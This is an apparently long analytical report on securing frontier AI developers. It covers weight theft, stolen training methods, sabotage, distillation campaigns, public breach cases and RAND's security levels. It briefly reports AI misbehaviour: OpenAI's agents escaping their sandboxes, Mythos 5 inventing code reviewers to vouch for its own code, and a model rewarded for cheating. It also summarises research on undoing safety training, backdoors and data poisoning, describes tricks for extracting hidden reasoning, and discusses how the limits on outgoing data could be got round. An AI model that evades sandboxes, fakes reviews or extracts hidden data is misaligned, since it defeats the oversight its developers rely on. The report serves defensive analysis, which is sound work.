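An attacker inside a frontier developer's network could steal many things besides the model. These assets differ in how quickly they lose value and in what else a thief needs to use them.

### Model weights

Some of a model's safeguards are separate programs, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers and monitoring tools that help staff find customers to ban. A thief who copies only the weights gets the model without these safeguards.

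Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Further training can undo this. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed nearly all refusals from some of Meta's open-weight models, using one graphics chip and less than $200 per model (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). Doing the same to today's much larger frontier models would cost more, but still very little compared with training a new model.

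The thief also needs enough chips to run the model. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need at least 35 H100s to hold a model of this size.

A government could easily afford that many, and so could some criminal groups. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that since November 2026, American export rules have required Chinese companies to get a licence to rent more than about 750 H100s in overseas data centres. A hacking team could run a stolen model for its own use with less than a twentieth of that, though serving millions of customers would take far more.

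Free software can run open-weight models, but a closed model may have an unpublished design. The thief would then also have to steal the code that runs it, or work out the design from the weights. Engineers who build large models could probably do this, but an ordinary criminal group might not.

Stolen weights soon stop being the best available. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2026 that a different model had taken the lead about every seven weeks, so a thief would have little time to sell stolen weights as the world's best model. But their value also depends on what the thief could get legally. In AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, so stolen weights would put a hacker roughly that far ahead of what anyone can download.

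A stolen model's commercial value would probably fall much faster than its value to a hacker. The model keeps its capabilities after newer ones are released. If it can find flaws in software that hospitals and power companies use, it remains dangerous until they fix those flaws.

A thief can also use stolen weights to train other models. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a company distilling its own model can train the new model on the original's internal activity as well as its answers. The thief could do the same, and the developer couldn't stop it by banning an account.

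### Algorithmic secrets

Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets as separate research problems. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

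Moonshot's claims about K3 suggest how much a training method might be worth. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) quotes Huang Zhenxin, head of the company's enterprise business, as saying that a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) gets the results of 40 trillion units of training data from 20 trillion. Huang says this halves the cost of reaching the same performance. If he is right, a company that stole such a method could do a $200 million training run for $100 million and make a similar saving on the next one.

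That would help most where chips are scarce, since halving the computation a model needs has much the same effect as doubling the number of chips. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power.

A stolen method is harder to use than stolen weights, because the thief needs enough chips to train a frontier model and researchers who can make the method work in a different system. A method also loses its value as a secret if someone publishes it or discovers it independently. Moonshot, for example, described one of K3's main techniques in a technical report four months before releasing the model.

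A state or company with its own frontier models would probably gain more from stealing methods than weights, while an attacker who only wants to use a powerful model would gain more from the weights.

### Data, code and computing power

Much of a model's training data comes from the public internet, so stealing that part mainly saves the attacker the work of collecting and cleaning it. Data that the company bought or made, such as examples written by experts and practice tasks for agents, is harder to replace. The company's code shows how its methods fit together and may reveal security flaws that help the attacker break in again.

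Customer data is valuable even to an attacker with no interest in building AI. People share private documents and unreleased software with chatbots, and ask them about their health or work. An intelligence service could use this data to learn what a ministry is planning or to find an employee it could blackmail, and the company could not make the data private again.

An intruder who controlled a developer's computing power could run the model on the company's machines, without copying terabytes out or buying chips. The company would probably notice heavy use eventually. A leading state has its own data centres, so stolen computing power matters less to it than to an AI system acting on its own initiative, which needs someone else's computers to keep running. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, weakened when many of the agents' runs ended.

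An attacker could also exploit the trust that other firms place in an AI company's software. A programming agent often has permission to change files and run commands on a customer's computer. If an attacker altered the agent's software, one update could carry malicious code to thousands of customers, as happened with SolarWinds. Tampering with popular models on Hugging Face could do similar damage. A state that mainly wants to reach banks or government agencies could find this access more valuable than any model it could steal.

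### Sabotage

An attacker may want to damage a developer's work without stealing anything. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society which security problems mattered most. The top priority was a government strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets.

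Interrupting a training run is the crudest way to sabotage it, and large runs already break down often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that one run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because engineers could restart it from saved copies. A saboteur could hide a few extra crashes among the ordinary ones, but they would barely slow the company down. Destroying the saved copies would do more harm, unless the company had other backups.

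A small change to the code or data could do more damage, because the run would continue but produce a worse model, and researchers might blame one of their own ideas. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a change could go unnoticed, since faulty training exercises accidentally rewarded its research model for cheating.

An attacker could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), taught models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase by adding documents to their training data. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Gibberish is easy to teach and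 does little harm. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a much larger model sabotage its users' work.

Safety training may not remove a backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure code when the year in their instructions was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models on examples designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

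Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden goal, without saying what it was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which was the only one without access to the weights and training data, did not. A developer has both for its own models, but the teams knew there was something to find, and a developer with no reason for suspicion might not look. The search would also be harder if the attacker had altered the records of the training data.

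Suspected sabotage can cause delay too. A company that discovers an intruder in its training system has to establish what the intruder changed, and may have to repeat months of work if it can't be sure. Barnett and Scher describe a future in which states slow each other's AI development by threatening sabotage.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the original's answers. Companies often use this standard technique to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models without permission. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China.

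A model's chain of thought is especially useful for training because it shows how the model reached its answer. Developers usually hide most of it from customers. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had stopped a campaign to extract this hidden reasoning. In one technique, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out. They did not break the encryption themselves, enter a database or read other users' conversations.

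OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group. The campaign started small on 1 July. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked over 15,000 users to similar requests and had blocked the campaign by 28 July.

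Business Today suggests that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to help train K3. This campaign is unlikely to explain K3's abilities, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the surge. Requests made before the release might have contributed a little, but later ones could only have helped an update or another model.

Even so, 16,000 requests could be useful. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to make 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

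Anthropic's accusations involve much larger numbers. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report named at least seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these figures from it:

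| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Method that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | An instruction in every request made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | It secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, and replayed hidden reasoning between sessions |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | It passed on requests from customers who used its models through outside tools |
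| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million, June and July | It rotated 273 accounts to collect reasoning for its own models |

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic did not publish the data. It also has an interest in the dispute, since it competes with these companies and uses the accusations to argue for export controls.

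The US government made similar accusations in September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies and said they had probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Chinese government may have known about the campaign without ordering it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that official policy encouraged distillation but did not tell companies to distil American models.

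#### The replies

Before OpenAI accused it, Moonshot had denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation. Huang said on 21 July that the improvement came from original changes to the model's design. Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema* notes that Moonshot had not publicly answered OpenAI's accusation when the news site The Register covered it. Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's February claims. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Anthropic accused it again in October.

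China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. That is true of distillation in general but does not address the claims about fake accounts and hidden reasoning.

Some independent researchers also objected that American officials had produced no evidence about K3, according to a July report (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI and Anthropic have since described campaigns they link to Moonshot, but neither account shows how much K3 gained from them. Even Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who criticised K3, acknowledged that distillation could not explain its performance.

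#### How much distillation helps

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, data and model design.

The effect of new defences is some of the best evidence that distillation matters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's defences cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, but people familiar with the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that such defences had slowed both. One source said Moonshot had begun distilling Google and Meta models instead. These sources are anonymous, and American chip restrictions also threaten to delay both companies' next models.

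#### What distillation cannot copy

In distillation, the copier trains its own model on a sample of the original model's answers, which is not enough to reproduce everything the original can do. The copier does not get the original's weights or the secret methods behind them. It also needs a capable model to start with and the computing power to train it.

An attacker can extract abilities only from models it can access, which rules out those a company keeps for internal use. Strong defences can also protect a public model. Anthropic says Z.ai first tried to extract the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found the defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

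As Meserole warned, the original's safeguards may not carry over either, although the copier could add its own.

Distillation also doesn't give a rival access to other customers' data or a way to tamper with the developer's systems. But a rival can use a model for more than producing examples to imitate. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs. This is closer to hiring a skilled engineer than to stealing a competitor's plans, and the results could remain useful after Anthropic blocked the accounts.

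## How have AI companies been breached and spied on?

Distillation exploits a service that AI companies sell. Other people have accessed material the companies meant to keep private, such as source code, chip designs and staff conversations. Some were security researchers who reported what they found, and others were employees. Prosecutors have investigated whether foreign governments were behind two of the cases but have not yet proved a link in either.

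### Three researchers and a rival's model

In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI. No public case comes closer to one AI developer attacking another with its own model, but Anthropic did not choose the target. According to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, the researchers had a version of Claude that Anthropic offers to qualified security professionals. It has fewer restrictions on hacking than the ordinary version.

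Bradbury (2026) explains in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that the attack began at OpenAI's public help forum. The forum runs on a program called Discourse, which used the software library libheif to process uploaded pictures. A flaw in libheif let an attacker take control of the forum's server by uploading a specially made picture.

People signed in to the help forum with their OpenAI accounts. A weakness in OpenAI's login system let the researchers take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had done so, including OpenAI employees, along with their accounts for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One employee had connected Codex to the company's private code on GitHub. Less than 72 hours after starting, the researchers proved they had access to that code by telling Codex to propose a harmless change to it.

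Claude did the hardest technical step. The older Opus 4.8 found the flaw in libheif but could not turn it into a reliable attack. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which built a working attack overnight through repeated attempts on a practice copy of the forum. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that the researchers uploaded the picture and carried out the later steps by hand, so the attack was much less autonomous than the one on Hugging Face earlier that month.

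The researchers say they spent less than $3,000 on AI over two months, which covered work on the same flaw at several companies, including Slack, Zoom and Meta. Claude adapted the attack to each company within a day or two. The researchers sent thousands of pictures and repeatedly crashed the companies' image software, but they know of only one company that noticed, Shopify, though others may have noticed without saying so.

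The researchers were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but their permission may not have covered the whole attack. OpenAI paid them $6,500 for the login flaw, not for the break-in at the forum. It said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", according to The Hacker News (2026).

Hacktron says that OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the report, and that the team stopped as soon as it had proved its access, without studying or downloading the code. A thief could have gone further, and Tom's Hardware reports that the employee's account was also linked to Slack and email.

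### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic had a similar breach that autumn. Cathedral, an American security start-up only a few months old, got into the company's internal systems and reported its findings in early October, also through a bug bounty programme. The Washington Post made the case public on 26 October.

TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral's staff tried and failed for a few days before AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. According to Inc. Russia, the staff first attacked Anthropic's own software, then turned to the sales and administration programs that Anthropic buys from other companies. The agents may have succeeded partly because these new targets were easier to break into.

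From there, Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic says the systems also held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

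Cathedral and Anthropic both had money at stake. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and had recently won contracts from three federal agencies, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The best outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the Post. He considered them serious and said Anthropic could have done better.

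Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) argues that every AI developer builds its models behind strong defences but handles payroll and meetings with the same software as any other business. Infobae says that Hacktron, Cathedral and an employee accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI all got into the business side but did not get through the defences around the models.

The description of two companies is useful, but these cases are a poor test of the stronger defences. Hacktron stopped voluntarily, Cathedral says it limited itself, and a microphone cannot copy model weights. None of the public accounts describes an attempt to reach the weights, so they don't show whether one would have failed.

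### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential files about the data centres where the company trains its AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of them to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023.

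The files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. They were useful for building the systems that train AI models, but did not include a finished model.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then founded a Chinese company of his own. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which his company wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors say he had an intern use his ID card at Google's offices so he would appear to be at work while he was in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

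In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would be helping the Chinese government. The timing weakened the prosecution's case, because Ding applied to a government-backed programme for attracting talent to China in late 2023, months after the uploads that the jury had convicted him for.

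The trade secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. Judge Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and on 1 September sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

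The surviving evidence indicates that Ding stole for his own business. China might have benefited, but that would not make him a Chinese government spy.

His lawyers argued at trial that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the same material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury did not accept this as a defence. If it is true, many other people could have copied the files too, which reflects badly on Google's security.

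### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television. OpenAI used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials.

Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use an electronic device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not yet proved the allegations in court. OpenAI has dismissed him.

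According to the complaint described in National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, cameras showed Alfozan near the room several times, although he had no permission to enter it. Investigators believe he planted the recorder around 28 September. On 5 October, after OpenAI had found it, he allegedly returned and looked behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

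Prosecutors say a chatbot account that they link to both Alfozan and his spouse contained questions about building and hiding recorders. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) lists prompts about making the device start when somebody spoke and encrypting its memory card. OpenAI says it used AI to identify the culprit.

OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated". But if an employee built it with a chatbot's help, many other people could have done the same.

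According to a court filing described in a Reuters investigation that NDTV republished, Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool at OpenAI to find out which company officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

These details would fit either spying for a government or an employee seeking an advantage in his next job. Alfozan's lawyer denies any foreign involvement. The authorities have not established that the Saudi government directed him or that any recording reached a foreign government.

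OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in that room could still have captured valuable information. According to Mint, Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that someone can learn what a company is working on, and with whom, without stealing a model.

### What OpenAI's staff say

Several former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised by the discovery of the recorder. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of those staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

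The five people's main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. The five also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

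Three people said that OpenAI employees often modified the company's sandboxes and other internal tools, and that nobody consistently checked the changes for security flaws.

OpenAI disputes parts of this account. It says much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights. It also says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One person told Reuters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

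The sources are anonymous, and former employees may recall a company's faults more readily than its strengths. But events support two of their complaints. Hacktron reached the main repository through one employee's account, and OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes in July through flaws in an internal service. Neither event contradicts OpenAI's claim that it protects its most sensitive work better.

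An earlier break-in at OpenAI also fits the complaints. In 2023, an outsider got into the company's Slack and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the hacker saw only channels that were open to the whole company, which means staff had discussed GPT-4 where all their colleagues could read it. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI believed the hacker was one person with no links to a foreign power, and did not consider the break-in a threat to national security.

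Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, was more worried. He wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the break-in. OpenAI later dismissed him and says the dismissal was unrelated to the memo.

Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, blames competition. He wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Competition would explain why repeated warnings had little effect, and it would affect OpenAI's rivals too.

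### Are there spies inside the companies?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, has said he is "90% certain" that rival spies are inside the AI laboratories. The claim is bolder if he means all of the laboratories than if he means at least one.

Suppose five laboratories each have the same independent chance of employing a spy. That chance has to be only 37% to make it 90% likely that at least one of them does, but 98% to make it 90% likely that all five do. It is therefore much easier to believe that at least one laboratory employs a spy than that all of them do.

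AI companies act as though spies are trying to get in. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the NSA sits on its board. Meta keeps its most advanced AI team in a building that other employees cannot enter.

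Anthropic also wrote, in a filing before it listed its shares, that people using false identities have applied for jobs at the company and that it expects more to do so. It warned that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in such filings, but Anthropic reported the applications under false identities as something that had already happened.

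Neither Anthropic's filing nor the hiring of former intelligence officers shows that a spy has got into an AI company. The filing is about applicants, and Anthropic would presumably have turned away any it recognised as spies. The hiring shows that a company takes the threat seriously, which it would do whether or not a spy had already got in.

The two criminal cases do not settle the question either. Ding secretly worked for Chinese companies for more than a year while employed at Google, but the court did not find enough evidence that he meant to help China's government. The case against Alfozan is unproven, and prosecutors have not publicly shown that he worked for a state.

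The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence against Coxon's claim. A good spy would not appear in court records, and many of RAND's experts knew of state attacks that never became public. States also have a strong motive, and former OpenAI employees describe a company where one recruit could have learned a lot.

States have therefore probably tried to place or recruit people at leading AI companies, and it is quite plausible that at least one has succeeded. The public evidence does not justify a figure as high as 90%. Coxon may know more from his time at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check that.

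### The easiest way in

| Case | First way in | Needed a software flaw? | What the person or team reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | His own work account | No | Designs for AI chips and data centres |
| Hacktron at OpenAI | A picture uploaded to a public forum | Yes | The main code repository |
| Alfozan at OpenAI (alleged) | His access to the building | No | An executive conference room |
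| Cathedral at Anthropic | Suppliers' business software | Yes | Staff messages about advanced models |

Ding could use his own login details, and Alfozan, if the allegations against him are true, could walk to the conference room. Employees who do this take a personal risk, because the company knows their names and the police can find them, whereas a hacker abroad is much harder to arrest.

The two teams of outsiders needed software flaws, which used to take scarce expertise to find. AI is making them cheaper to find, as Hacktron's bill of less than $3,000 suggests. The flaws may not have to be new. Bradbury credits Claude with discovering the one in libheif, but Tom's Hardware describes the forum's copy of the library as outdated. If it was, a routine update might have fixed the flaw.

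The flaw in libheif gave the researchers access only to the forum. They reached OpenAI's code because one login worked for several services and an employee had linked those services. The agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly used software flaws to get in and stolen credentials to spread. In both attacks, the flaws mattered less than the access the companies had already given to trusted accounts and programs.

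These cases are not a representative sample of how AI companies are breached. Bug bounty programmes usually forbid researchers to deceive or bribe staff, so their reports are mostly about software. Defendants in criminal trials tend to be employees, because the police can identify and arrest them. A foreign hacker who quietly used a stolen password would probably not appear in either source.

A state that can recruit or pressure an employee can probably get a company's plans and methods most easily through that person's ordinary access. An attacker without an insider would do better to start with a less closely guarded system, such as a forum or a supplier's program, then look for an account that gives deeper access. Model weights may be much harder to reach either way, but nobody in these cases is known to have tried.

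## What defences would hold against a state-level attacker?

Model weights are in one way easier to protect than a company's plans or methods. They fill terabytes and few people need to read them, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's design. This is partly why RAND chose to focus on defending weights. Its third, fourth and fifth security levels are meant to stop, respectively, gangs and insiders, ordinary state operations, and the top-priority operations of the strongest states. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

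| | SL3 adds | SL4 adds | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | At most 100 with flexible but output-limited access, 50 with direct access, 20 who can make copies | A delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the access software | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Storage | A few central stores on dedicated machines | Physically separate setups with few, simple connections | A completely isolated network or a sealed hardware module |
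| Outgoing data | Caps on some users, for example 1% of the weights' size a year | A hardware cap on all connections together, for example 5% a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network, after review |
| Buildings | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, frequent patrols | Guards on every route, no phones or laptops nearby | Several armed guards, frequent equipment inspections |
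| Staff | Background checks, with screening every six months for people with access | Closer monitoring, occasional integrity tests | Personal protection for people who handle secrets |
| Suppliers | Reputable hardware makers | Audited code in all hardware | In-house products or ones that a highly reliable source recommends |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

### How the measures work

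If fewer people are authorised to use the weights, spies have fewer employees to bribe and hackers have fewer laptops worth taking over. Some of RAND's experts said the weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

Better software can ease this conflict by letting researchers use a model without reading its weights. A researcher sends in data and gets back the model's results, or the signals needed to train it further. Security staff have to check this software carefully, because a thief can extract all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns even one. Many popular tools for debugging and studying models need full access, so researchers would have to replace them or work in an isolated room.

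Limiting who has access achieves little if each person can lend that access to dozens of AI agents. Hacktron reached OpenAI's code through an employee's programming agent. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, therefore recommend that organisations treat AI models as possible insiders, test them in the setting where they will be used, monitor them continuously and be ready to revoke their access. Their memo addresses the US government, but the advice also suits AI developers. They go too far in calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff, because a company can record everything an agent does, which it cannot do with an employee, and an agent can run as hundreds of copies.

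SL3 requires two people to approve any change to the software that controls the weights, and nobody may be able to bypass this rule. An intruder who has taken over two employees' computers could still propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. The 24-hour delay at SL4 gives other staff time to notice the change and block it. The second approver also has to be a verified person, because in AISI's tests Mythos 5 invented reviewers to vouch for its code.

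Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder on that computer can then read them. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights and running the model inside a sealed area of the chip. This area creates and keeps its own key and runs only code that the company has audited and signed, and that code releases only the model's answer. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step for protecting weights, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and did not resist physical tampering.

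SL5 goes further with a sealed module that would hold the weights permanently and have no command for getting them out. A tamper-proof case would protect it from thieves in the building. Companies that issue the internet's basic security certificates already guard their secret keys in a similar way, but RAND knew of no working module for AI. A large model is harder to seal than a tiny key because it is spread over dozens of chips that constantly exchange data.

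Guards and locks matter because digital defences cannot stop someone from walking out with a drive. Vetting and monitoring guard against people who have permission to be there. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking secrets, in which colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. SL4 proposes a programme like the one that checks the reliability of Americans who work with nuclear weapons. Trusted hardware is harder to arrange, since a company would need to audit the code inside its network cards and AI chips, where RAND found particularly large gaps.

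RAND requires independent layers because a capable attacker will have some zero-days. A layer counts only if it would hold after all the others failed, and testers have to attack each one separately. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of four layers has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting through all four if the layers are independent, but a one-in-ten chance if a single flaw opens them all.

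AI may have weakened the assumption behind these numbers. RAND gave SL3 two layers because it assumed that criminals and insiders would only occasionally have a previously unknown flaw, for which it cited market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million. Hacktron's researchers spent less than a third of the lowest price on AI, though their flaw may not have been new. If gangs can now find such flaws cheaply, two layers may no longer stop them. SL3 also allows a week to install critical fixes on live systems, which looks slow given that Claude built a working attack overnight.

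### Limits on outgoing data

A company that cannot keep every intruder out can still make its weights slow to copy. A model with 1 trillion parameters at one byte each fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

Whether 93 days is long enough depends on how quickly the company would notice the theft. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents within days, but the SolarWinds hackers went undetected for more than a year. The thief may also not need all the data. Models can still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, which halves the size in this example. Even part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to set their caps as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

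| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 50 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| A 4-bit version, 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 10 years |
| A tenth of the full size, 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 9 days | 2 years |

The last column applies RAND's example cap for SL4, which is 5% of the weights' size a year. That is about 80 times stricter than 1 megabit per second and would defeat even a patient spy in most cases. SL4 also requires the cap to be in the hardware, for instance a cable that cannot carry more, so that an intruder who controls a computer cannot lift the cap by changing its settings.

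RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these caps. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to work with, while others said they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The second group has a strong point about public services. If a token takes about four bytes, 50 gigabytes a year allows roughly 400 tokens per second, enough for perhaps ten people reading answers at once. RAND lets a company divide its machines into many protected setups, each with its own cap, but a thief who controlled 20 of them could take a different 5% of the model from each and have a full copy within a year.

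Caps are easier to defend for the copies that researchers use, because those do not have to answer millions of customers. Even there, the size of the cap matters. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to copy a terabyte, but a hacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or ten months for the 4-bit version. RAND's other example for SL3, a total of 1% a year, is 60 times stricter and much safer.

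For a public model, the company has to rely more on restricting the type of output than on limiting its volume. Under SL3, the service can return only text or similarly narrow results, and monitors look for long stretches of unreadable output or sudden jumps in traffic. A skilled thief could try to disguise weights as ordinary answers, but that would slow the theft further.

A cap on outbound data does not protect a copy of the model's weights that a researcher has left on a server without one, or training methods that fit in a short message. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that protecting methods from the strongest states could require isolated sites and limits on staff's travel, remote work and communication.

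### What takes months and what takes years

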